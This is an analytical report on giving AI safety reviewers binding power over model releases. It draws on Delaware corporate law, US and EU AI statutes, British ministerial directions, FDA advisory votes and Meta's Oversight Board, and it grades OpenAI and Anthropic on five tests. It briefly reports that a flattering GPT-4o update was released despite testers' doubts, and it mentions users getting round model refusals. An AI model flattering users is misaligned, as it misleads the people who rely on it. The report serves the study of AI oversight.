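| Anthropic's paused releases (by November 2026) | Not named | Not public | Held until classifiers improve | Chief executive's essay | Same |

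Google's release of Bard is the strongest case for giving safety reviewers a veto, but only if the two reviewers themselves had held it. Their director would presumably not have used a veto, since she removed their recommendation from the report.

Whether a veto would have stopped the April 2025 update depends on the grounds for refusal that the rules allowed. If testers had to cite a failed test or a missing safeguard, they could not have refused. If they could refuse on their own judgement, they might have stopped the launch, but testers who thought the model slightly off and could see that users liked it may not have wanted to block it.

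The board already had the power it needed, but Microsoft started the tests without its approval. A stronger rule would have helped less than a practical barrier, such as keeping the model off Bing's servers until someone recorded the board's approval. In June 2026, the people closest to the evidence advised OpenAI that it did not have to stop, so giving them a veto would have changed nothing unless it also changed how they judged the risk.

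GPT-4o is harder to classify. The testers never formally refused, so they would not have used a veto on the day of the decision. But OpenAI's leaders set the launch date knowing that the testers could not delay it. If the testers had held a veto, the leaders might have given them more than a week.

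## What makes a refusal binding

A veto would have helped the people who tested GPT-4o only if OpenAI's leaders could not have revoked it. Leaders who want to launch a model despite a refusal can ignore the refusal, rewrite the policy behind it or replace the reviewer. To stop them, the reviewer needs support from something the leaders cannot change alone, such as the company's charter, a contract with an outsider, a separate body that controls the company, or the law.

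### What a board can give away

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*) puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how long officers serve.

A board that gives its head of safety a veto can also take it away. Suppose the board resolves that no model may be released without the head of safety's signature, and the head of safety then refuses to sign. The board can repeal the resolution the same day. It could also appoint someone more willing to sign, though that would look worse.

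A promise never to repeal the resolution would probably not help. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's judgment in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024) reviewed decades of cases on what directors may delegate. They may delegate tasks to officers and employees, but they break section 141(a) if they delegate a core task and bind themselves to accept the result. In one case, a board let an appraiser fix the terms of a share exchange within upper and lower limits. The court rejected the arrangement because the directors had committed the company before seeing the appraisal. A board that promised to accept every refusal from its head of safety, whatever the evidence, would be doing something similar.

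Bylaws have the same limit, because Delaware's courts allow a bylaw to set the process directors follow but not to dictate their decision. A bylaw could require a written safety review and a board vote before each major release, but it probably could not make the reviewer's answer final.

A company's board can give its full power over releases to a committee only if every member is a director of that company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could not be such a committee because it consists of company leaders. The Safety and Security Committee could not be one either, because it belongs to the Foundation's board and its chair is not a director of the company.

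Directors may also make it expensive to overrule someone. In one case Laster discusses, a chief executive's contract let him resign and collect up to $20 million if he decided in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court let the contract stand because the board could still make decisions that would trigger the payment. But a payment can be too large. A court allowed shareholders to challenge a contract under which another chief executive stood to receive as much as $1 billion if a third of the board changed.

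A developer could adapt the smaller contract by agreeing to pay $20 million to an unrelated charity whenever the board released a model over the head of safety's refusal. Paying the head of safety instead would be foolish, because they would profit from refusing models that the board was sure to release.

### Charters and shareholder contracts

Under section 141(a), a charter can assign the board's powers to somebody else, which a resolution cannot do. A charter could give decisions on dangerous models to a safety officer. It could also give one director several votes, which would normally count in committees too. Laster mentions a third device, a single "golden share" with special voting rights, which a company could issue to an outside safety body.

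Changing a charter normally takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote, so a chief executive cannot do it quickly or alone. This protection is weaker where the chief executive controls the shareholder vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

The Moelis case was about whether a contract could have the same effect. Ken Moelis took the investment bank he had founded public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company agreed that its board would need his written consent for eighteen kinds of action, which covered nearly everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and Laster ruled that these consent rights violated section 141(a). He said Moelis could have obtained most of them lawfully through the charter.

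Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. The change took effect on 1 August 2024, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Corporate Law 2024 Year in Review*. The section, in Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a company sign a contract with a current or future shareholder that requires the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before the company takes a specified action. A court will not enforce a term that conflicts with the charter or that Delaware law would forbid even in a charter.

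This appears to allow a safety reviewer to hold a real veto. A developer could agree with one of its shareholders not to release any model above a certain capability without a named reviewer's consent. The reviewer would not need to own shares, but the shareholder, as the other party to the contract, would normally be the one to sue if the developer broke its promise. The veto therefore depends on that shareholder's willingness to go to court. A venture fund hoping for a quick profit would be a poor choice, because it could agree with the company to cancel the contract just before a launch. The OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better choice.

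In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without deciding whether he was right about section 141(a). Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the pension fund sued nine years after the agreement became public, which was too late. The delay mattered because the court considered the consent rights "voidable", meaning they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. Jenkins (2026), in *Stockholders Agreements*, was a little disappointed that the court said so little about the merits.

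A legally doubtful veto may therefore survive if nobody challenges it for long enough. This gives a reviewer little protection, because a challenge is most likely the first time a refusal costs somebody money. The new section makes the question less important for vetoes granted since August 2024. Lawyers describe its effect on older contracts differently. Hoggatt and colleagues say the change was not retroactive, while the law firm Baker Donelson says it was, except for lawsuits already finished or under way.

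An ordinary commercial contract can restrict a company too. Laster accepted that a lender may forbid a borrower to pay dividends, because such terms are part of a business deal and do not change who governs the company. By the same reasoning, a data-centre owner could probably refuse to host a model until an outside tester had passed it.

### Whether a veto takes responsibility from the people who should have it

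Delaware's rule reflects a serious objection to vetoes. Directors answer for what a company does. They owe it and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, and shareholders can vote them out, whereas nobody elects a safety reviewer. If a reviewer blocks a model and the company fails as a result, the directors have to answer for a decision they did not make.

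Moelis's company replied that he held only vetoes, so the board could still exercise its own judgement. Laster disagreed, writing that a board that needs someone's permission is like a management team proposing options for somebody else to approve. He left open whether a shorter list of consent rights would be acceptable. A safety reviewer's veto would cover only one kind of decision, but that kind may be the most important at a company that sells AI models.

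Directors do not give up their responsibility when they take a reviewer's advice. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from employees or from carefully chosen experts. A board that reads the test results and accepts a refusal has made a decision and can defend it. The legal difficulty arises when the board agrees in advance to accept refusals it has not seen.

A charter that gives a safety officer the board's power to decide on releases probably also transfers the duties that go with it, because Section 141(a) refers to the board's "powers and duties". Shareholders might then be able to sue the officer over a careless refusal, so good candidates would probably want insurance before taking the job.

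The objection also assumes that directors are accountable to the right people. Directors who answer only to shareholders are not accountable to the outsiders who may bear much of the harm from a bad launch. OpenAI is a partial exception because the directors of its company are supposed to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety decisions.

I would be misleading to treat every veto alike here, because the objection depends on whom the reviewer can stop.

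The objection is sound if even the board cannot overrule the reviewer. It is much weaker if the reviewer can stop the chief executive but not the board, because the directors then keep their responsibility and have to vote for the model's release themselves if they want it.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI combines several of these devices. The company's charter contains the rule about considering only the mission. The Foundation owns a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain adds that the company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission or amends its charter in a way that disadvantages those shares.

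The safety committee's right to approve the company's actions rests on a contract. Section 122(18) seems to permit such a contract, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But OpenAI has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell who may sue under it or amend it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware made these arrangements a condition of the 2025 restructuring. California's did so in a signed agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's in a conditional statement of no objection. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Delaware statement gives the committee the power to stop the release of a new product.

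These agreements come closer than any of the AI laws discussed below to requiring a developer to obey its reviewers. But those reviewers are the directors on the committee, and OpenAI's chief executive may still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking either agreement.

If the company released a model that the committee had refused, the Foundation could presumably sue under the contract or replace the company's directors. An attorney general could also go to court. The Foundation, a nonprofit, signed California's agreement, so a claim for breach would most naturally be against the Foundation, which would then have to make the company comply. Attorneys general also supervise charities and could argue that the Foundation had neglected its charitable purpose.

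Under the Delaware Code, the attorney general can also sue to stop a corporation's unauthorised business or to dissolve it. Dissolving OpenAI over one model is too drastic to be a believable threat. A court order to suspend the release is more plausible, if the state finds out in time.

Finding out may be the hardest part, because the committee works in confidence and nobody outside knows what OpenAI tells the attorneys general at their regular meetings. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. Not For Private Gain's summary of that list does not include a change to the committee's contract. Delaware should still learn of such a change, because the state is to receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware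 Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer a request for details about safeguards for the Foundation's independence. Zico Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays partly answers Weissman's criticism, but the attorneys general can enforce a refusal only if the committee makes one.

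Even an attorney general willing to sue may be too late, because a lawsuit usually takes months or years and a release takes a day.

### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

The laws and codes written for AI developers mostly require a company to have a procedure and follow it.

| Instrument | Must the developer obey its safety staff? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if its published framework says so | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
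| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only if its published framework says so | Penalties of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An audit alone would not require it | State legislation |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it carries fines |
| White House Accord | No | None |

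California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the developer's internal governance and how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who should make that decision.

A chief executive who launches a model against a reviewer's advice violates SB 53 only if the company's framework makes the reviewer's refusal final. SB 53 can therefore make a voluntary veto legally binding, but only while the company keeps it in the framework. The company can remove the veto if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

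The penalty is small for companies of this size. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and any such developer takes in $1 million in less than a day. The law also penalizes a company only for breaking its own promises, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep a reviewer's powers out of the framework. This may partly explain why OpenAI promises less in its compliance document than in its older policy.

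SB 53 does more to protect the reviewer's job. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which fairly describes safety reviewers. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and regularly update their officers and directors on what is reported through it. An overruled reviewer can therefore take the objection further with some protection against dismissal, but the developer can start selling the model in the meantime.

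The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A reviewer's memo describing such a risk would have been evidence against an executive who ignored it. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach more closely. It places a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so has staff who are familiar with model validation.

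Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can reveal that a company skipped its own safety review or launched before the required approval. Outsiders might not otherwise learn this. But if the company's procedure lets the chief executive reject the reviewer's advice, and the chief executive does so and completes the required paperwork, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its procedure should find nothing wrong.

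The European Union's Code of Practice goes further on internal oversight. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and to provide independent assurance. They also promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk, for instance by letting staff challenge decisions and giving risk assessors enough independence. Of the five, the code comes closest to the bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge.

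Signatories to the Code may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. The Code does not give the risk assessors the final word. The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than the Code gives any reviewer. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. In Europe, a developer that overrules its own staff therefore has to consider that a regulator may later agree with them.

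The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no one can enforce it in court. American bank guidance has not been enforceable since April either, but examiners can still act against unsafe practices at a bank that ignores its validators. A developer that ignores the Accord risks mainly embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

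### The ministerial direction

The British government has a procedure for overruling an official who objects to spending public money. A department's most senior official is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to fund something the accounting officer considers irregular, improper, unworkable or poor value, the officer must object and ask for a written instruction, known as a ministerial direction.

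The official must then carry out the direction, but the minister takes responsibility for it. The papers go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee. The department normally publishes the direction too, unless there is a good reason for secrecy.

The accounting officer has no veto. A minister can always go ahead, but has to sign a document that will be very embarrassing if the official turns out to be right. In 2015, the Cabinet Office's senior official objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity in financial trouble. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed within days of receiving the money.

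Sometimes even a public objection doesn't stop a decision. In April 2022, the Home Office's most senior official told Priti Patel, the home secretary, that there was not enough evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter others from coming to Britain. Patel directed him to proceed, and the department published their letters within days. The next government put the cost of the policy at £700 million and said only four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

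Ministers gave only a handful of directions under the coalition government of 2010 to 2015, but about 20 in 2020 alone, most of them for pandemic schemes. Officials could not show that emergency loans or subsidised restaurant meals met the usual test of value for money, and some probably welcomed a direction because it let them act quickly without pretending that the schemes passed. The increase therefore does not show that ministers had become reckless. A low number is as ambiguous as a low rate of refusals or overrides, because officials may avoid asking for a direction when an argument with a minister could harm their careers.

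An AI developer could adopt much of this procedure without changing its charter. If the safety reviewer refused to approve a model, the chief executive could release it only by signing an instruction that answered the reviewer's written objections. The company would send both documents to the board's safety committee and its outside auditor, and publish them after removing anything useful to an attacker. OpenAI does not currently promise even to record why its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

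The copy would matter less than in Britain, where MPs can summon the official and question the minister in Parliament. A company's auditor has no such power, and a board committee may be reluctant to confront the chief executive. A release can also be harder to undo than a grant, particularly if the developer publishes the model's weights. The instruction could therefore take effect after a week's delay, so that the board could read the reviewer's objections before the company released the model.

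## Whether advisory review can be effective challenge

A chief executive who must sign a public instruction and wait a week can still release the model, so the safety reviewer remains an adviser. Someone who wants reviewers to have a veto might argue that advice can never meet the bank supervisors' standard of effective challenge:

1. Challenge is effective only if the challenger has influence.
2. A challenger has influence only with the authority to block.
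3. Advisory reviewers have no authority to block.
4. So advisory review is not effective challenge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

Effective challenge requires influence almost by definition. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that challengers should be able to "produce appropriate changes", and a critic whom everybody ignores produces none. A reviewer can also have influence just by existing, because developers who expect a review are more careful, and that care changes the model before the review begins.

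Reviewers who only advise cannot, by definition, block a release, but real groups often have other powers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, also determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The argument therefore doesn't cover everything the group does, but it does apply to the group's opinion on whether the safeguards are good enough, which is often the question that matters in launch week.

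That leaves the claim that influence requires the authority to block, which is much easier to dispute.

### Authority, stature and support

The 2011 guidance attributes influence to "a combination of" explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. On a strict reading, a reviewer needs all three. A validator who has a good reputation and the chief executive's support, but no written authority, may lose influence when the chief executive leaves or when a launch is worth enough money. Rosenbacke and colleagues take a similar view of AI companies.

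On a looser reading, one source of influence can make up for another, and results matter most. The best support is a later sentence in the guidance: "Influence may be demonstrated by a pattern of actual instances" in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use appropriately. A validator who reported twelve faulty models and got nine repaired has influence, regardless of their position in the organisation.

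On either reading, the 2011 guidance does not make influence depend on the authority to block. Even if influence requires explicit authority, as the strict reading holds, the agencies gave validators that authority only to challenge and escalate, and left restrictions to control staff. A validator could therefore have all the explicit authority the agencies asked for and still be unable to block anything.

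The agencies said that challengers need enough influence to ensure that someone acts on a model's problems. The word "ensure" may imply that effective challenge requires a person who can stop the model, but that person need not be the validator. The validator could safely be an adviser because somebody else at the bank had the power to stop the model.

To provide effective challenge, a reviewer who only advises arguably needs a way to reach someone who can delay the release and has no personal interest in it going ahead. At OpenAI, the chief executive usually wants the launch, while the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay it and has less to gain from it. Whether the Safety Advisory Group provides effective challenge therefore depends heavily on whether its objections reach the committee. Banks can also lack a disinterested decision-maker, since supervisors allow business managers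 on the committees that approve models.

The looser reading also has a weakness, because most of a reviewer's record comes from routine decisions. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 recommendations. Ninety-nine would each prevent $1 million of damage, and the last would prevent $1 billion. The company accepts the 99 and rejects the last because following it would mean canceling a launch. It has then followed 99% of the advice but prevented only 9% of the damage. A high acceptance rate is reassuring only if some of the accepted recommendations were expensive for the company to follow.

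In 2026, the Federal Reserve leaned towards the looser reading, under which reviewers can provide effective challenge without a veto. It asked for influence "to effect any change" but said little about how a bank should provide it. Experience at banks gives this reading some support. JPMorgan's Model Review Group could refuse approval but approved a faulty model. Bank holding companies with senior, well-paid risk officers took less risk, whether or not those officers could block anything.

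### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists, for a nonbinding vote on the drug.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 advisory committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021 and compared the votes with the FDA's later decisions. By November 2022 the agency had acted in line with 262 of 298 votes (88%). Earlier studies cited in the paper found that the FDA disagreed with more of the votes, 22% from 2008 to 2015 and 28% for new drugs from 1997 to 2006.

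Some of this agreement is coincidence, because the committees and the FDA both favour most drugs. Of 207 new drugs in the comparison, the committees favoured 147 and the FDA eventually approved 162. If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would still match about 62% of the time. The actual rate, 88%, is well above that, but it overstates the advisers' power.

The outcomes of negative committee votes are more useful to a safety reviewer. The FDA later approved a third of the new drugs that received a negative vote (20 of 60), while it failed to approve only 5 of the 147 that received a positive vote.

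Even so, in many of those 20 approvals, the FDA was probably not rejecting the committee's advice. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for new evidence to appear. One year after a negative vote, the FDA had still not approved 88% of the drugs. Although the advisers had no power to delay approval, delay usually followed their objections. In six cases, the FDA consulted the committee again and approved the drug after the committee changed its mind.

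More often the FDA did not go back to the committee, so the advisers who had objected never said whether the new evidence satisfied them. Sometimes the agency approved a drug before it had the trial results that a committee had recommended waiting for, as it did with the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib.

It is hard to know how much of the agreement comes from persuasion. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the agency may arrange a committee to favour the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* provides some evidence on the second possibility. It found that half of the people who took part in 88 meetings were temporary members. If the FDA had filled those seats with allies, temporary members should have agreed with it more often than permanent ones.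 They did, by 87.5% to 80.7%, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The FDA can also reduce its advisers' influence by consulting them less often. Its committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues found that the share of new drugs that went before a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The rate of agreement between the agency and its advisers hardly changed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, concludes that the agency avoids calling advisers back before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. That may be right, but meeting counts can't establish a motive, and Daval and colleagues also mention the pandemic and the resources needed to prepare for meetings.

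The decline is a reason for concern about OpenAI's announcement in November that safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If the group reviewed only one launch in ten and management always took its advice, its acceptance rate would be 100%, but nine launches in ten would go ahead without its review.

The best-known case of the FDA overruling a committee is aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The committee voted against it almost unanimously, but the FDA approved it in June 2021. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later wrote the study of committee votes with Daval. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024.

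The committee's advice did not stop the approval. But the committee had met and voted in public, so doctors and Medicare knew its view, and each could refuse the drug. The vote may well have made it easier for them to refuse. An AI developer's customers do not see the safety reviewer's memo, so an overruled reviewer cannot count on anyone outside the company to take the objection seriously.

### Binding decisions and recommendations at Meta

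Meta's Oversight Board allows a more direct comparison because it gives the same company both binding decisions and advice. The Board is a panel of outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook, Instagram and Threads or leave it up. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. It may reject the Board's policy recommendations, but must respond to each one publicly within 60 days.

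Meta has honoured the Oversight Board's binding decisions, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years. The Board is judging its own success, but users would presumably complain if their posts stayed down after the Board ordered Meta to restore them. Estimates of how often Meta follows the Board's recommendations vary greatly depending on who is counting and what they count.

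| What the figure counts | Share of recommendations | Who counted | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta fully implemented it | 19% (60 of 315) | Oversight Board | August 2025 |
| Published information shows full or partial implementation | 34% (107 of 315) | Oversight Board | August 2025 |
| Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does | 74% of 317 | Oversight Board | August 2025 |
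| Meta has committed to implement it or to explore whether it can | 80% of 326 | Meta | December 2025 |

The first three rows come from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The categories in that report add up to 315, although the Board gives a total of 317. The last row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

Most of the gap between 19% and 80% consists of changes that Meta has promised but not completed. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* defines "implementing in full" to include changes that the company will make later. Among the policy recommendations in its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 6 as complete, 34 as in progress and 3 as long-term. The Board can also be generous in counting implementation. In its five-year report, it said that Meta had "implemented 75%" of its recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with its own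 table. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* then repeated the 75% as the share Meta had ultimately implemented.

Meta apparently obeys every binding decision and has demonstrably acted, at least in part, on about a third of the advice. This difference is not a strong case for binding power, because the two kinds of request are very different. Meta can restore a post in a minute with almost no effort, whereas a new policy may affect billions of users and take engineers months. Meta agreed in advance to be bound only on the decisions that are easy to carry out.

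The Board's advice may have changed Meta more than its binding decisions did. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions. One of its recommendations led Meta to label images and videos that people had made or altered with AI. Over 29 days that October, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of labelled content. A ruling on a single post reaches fewer people, though the number of views does not show that the labels did any good.

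The Board's influence is still limited, because Meta can change its policies without it. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful speech and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. In April the Board criticized the changes and made 17 recommendations, as described in The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), but the new rules had already been in force for three months.

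Meta also funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already given, but it can give less next time. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and discussed ending it after 2028. In May, Meta agreed to fund operations through 2028. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reports that the new funding is $13 million. The earlier commitment was at least $30 million a year, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). Platformer attributes the cuts to budget pressure and changed priorities, and nothing public suggests that Meta was punishing the Board for a decision. Even so, the Board has a reason to be tactful if it expects to negotiate its funding again in two years.

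### When the adviser is an employee

FDA advisers and Oversight Board members are outsiders. An FDA adviser who votes against a drug returns to a job at a hospital or university, whereas a safety reviewer at an AI developer who objects to a launch still works in the same office as the people who built the model. The reviewer may also own shares that would be worth more if the model sold well.

FDA officials also have different motives from AI executives. They get no share of a drug's profits and are likely to be blamed if it kills people. They probably want similar things to their advisers, which is when advice works best, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. I would be surprised if an executive with a product to sell followed negative advice as faithfully, so the FDA's figures are better read as an upper bound for AI developers than as a forecast.

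Employees have some advantages over outside advisers. They can see a model while it is still in training and suggest a repair before anyone has set a launch date, whereas an FDA committee normally meets after the company has applied for approval. The Oversight Board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". An employee can also explain a doubt at length. Members of the FDA's cancer-drug committee have to vote yes or no, and *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines how often they said they found that choice hard.

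The comparisons still show that people without a veto can change important decisions, and that the decision-maker can weaken them without rejecting their advice, by not asking for it or by paying for less of it. Neither is much evidence about advice given in private to someone who can fire the adviser.

### Five observable tests

Outsiders cannot measure a reviewer's influence directly, but the most important sign of it is a record of releases that the developer changed or delayed because of the reviewer's findings. The bank agencies use this test themselves. Meta's example shows that outsiders have to apply it strictly, so a promise to look into a problem should not count as a change. The record must also include how many releases reviewers examined and how many they never saw, or it will not show a decline like the one at the FDA.

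A developer should also answer its reviewers' recommendations in writing. Meta's 60-day rule requires the company to respond, though not to agree. A developer can still avoid the question in a written answer. When the Board asked Meta to report on its enforcement during the COVID-19 pandemic, Meta replied only about its efforts against COVID misinformation, a much narrower subject. The two sides later resolved the misunderstanding in conversation. A safety reviewer can guard against this problem by stating what result would settle the concern, such as a refusal rate of 95% on a named test.

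Direct access to the board matters because an adviser needs to reach someone who can stop the launch. The reviewer must be able to start the conversation. A briefing that executives write and deliver is not enough, because they could edit out the reviewer's recommendation, as happened to the two Google reviewers who objected to Bard.

The developer should log every override and later check whether the reviewer's warning was founded. The 2011 bank guidance offers a precedent, although it concerned a different sort of override, in which staff disregard a model's output. It told banks to record the reasons for these overrides and track how they turned out. If staff consistently did better than the model, the model probably needed work. Similarly, if overruled warnings keep proving unfounded, the reviewer is probably overcautious.

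The check has to cover more than whether a disaster followed. An executive who overrules 40 warnings, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, has about a two in three chance of seeing no catastrophe, and would then appear from the log to have been right 40 times. A better test would be whether the fault each warning described was real, for instance whether users did get round the model's refusals in the way the reviewer described.

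Finally, reviewers need protection from dismissal. Oversight Board members have fixed terms. An AI developer could similarly appoint its senior reviewers for several years and let only its own board's safety committee remove them. Junior testers would benefit indirectly, because their boss could report bad news with less risk of being fired.

On the looser reading of the bank guidance, a good record would be enough by itself for advisory review to count as effective challenge. The other four tests are still useful because they give some reason to expect the record to continue when a launch is worth billions.

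### How OpenAI and Anthropic do

In the table, "met" means public evidence supports the mark, and "unmet" means the company's published rules lack the protection or contradict it. Everything else is marked "unknown".

| Test | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's internal reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Record of changed or delayed releases | Met, narrowly | Unknown |
| Written answers to recommendations | Unmet | Unknown |
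| Direct access to the board | Unknown | Met under the 2025 policy; unknown now |
| Overrides logged and later checked | Unmet | Unknown |
| Protection from dismissal | Unmet | Unknown |

OpenAI slowed work on Astra after internal evaluations and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. A bank examiner would probably accept these as changes that followed from testing. OpenAI's one pass is still generous, because the company has not said what the Safety Advisory Group recommended in either case, and in April 2025 it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The board committee's two formal delays do not count here, because the committee is not an advisory body.

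When Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused releases, he did not say whether independent reviewers or the misuse classifiers' own developers had found the problem. This omission is almost the only reason Anthropic's mark differs from OpenAI's. If Anthropic said that its independent reviewers had found the problem, it would deserve the same mark as OpenAI.

OpenAI does not meet the criterion of written answers because neither of its frameworks requires Leadership to respond to the group's objections, though Leadership may respond at length in practice.

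The same gap explains the rating for overrides. OpenAI's public review of the GPT-4o update shows that the company can examine an override afterwards, but the review followed a scandal and is little evidence that the company examines overrides that stay private.

Board access is the hardest criterion to grade, and it may matter most. OpenAI passes if members of the Safety Advisory Group can use the promised contact between the board's safety committee and OpenAI's safety staff to warn that a release is about to go ahead against the group's advice. The group would then have a route to someone who can stop the release. OpenAI fails if the contact consists of scheduled presentations with executives in the room. It has not published enough to show which is closer to the truth.

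Anthropic's 2025 policy gets its mark because it required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to report certain deployment decisions to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust now receives regular briefings, but it is unclear who gives them or whether an overruled reviewer could ask for one.

OpenAI fails the test of protecting reviewers from dismissal because its leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for renewable one-year terms. This judgment does not rely on OpenAI's firing of three safety employees in October, since accounts of that episode differ. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan would be hard to remove because he is a co-founder, but his position does not protect the people who run the tests. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but it does not stop a manager at either company from declining to renew the term of a reviewer who is merely inconvenient.

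The table does not show that Anthropic is doing better, because OpenAI has described its advisory group in enough detail for outsiders to identify its weaknesses, while a company that publishes less about its reviewers has more unknowns. Bank validators would do no better on public evidence, since banks do not publish their validation files either, but a bank examiner can ask to read those files. The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in November could do something similar if the company let them see its release decisions and the objections to those decisions, as well as its models.

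OpenAI could fix its three failures without giving anyone a veto. Requiring a signed instruction for each override, like a British minister's, would supply the written answers. The board's safety committee could review each override afterward, and OpenAI could let only that committee remove a member of the advisory group.
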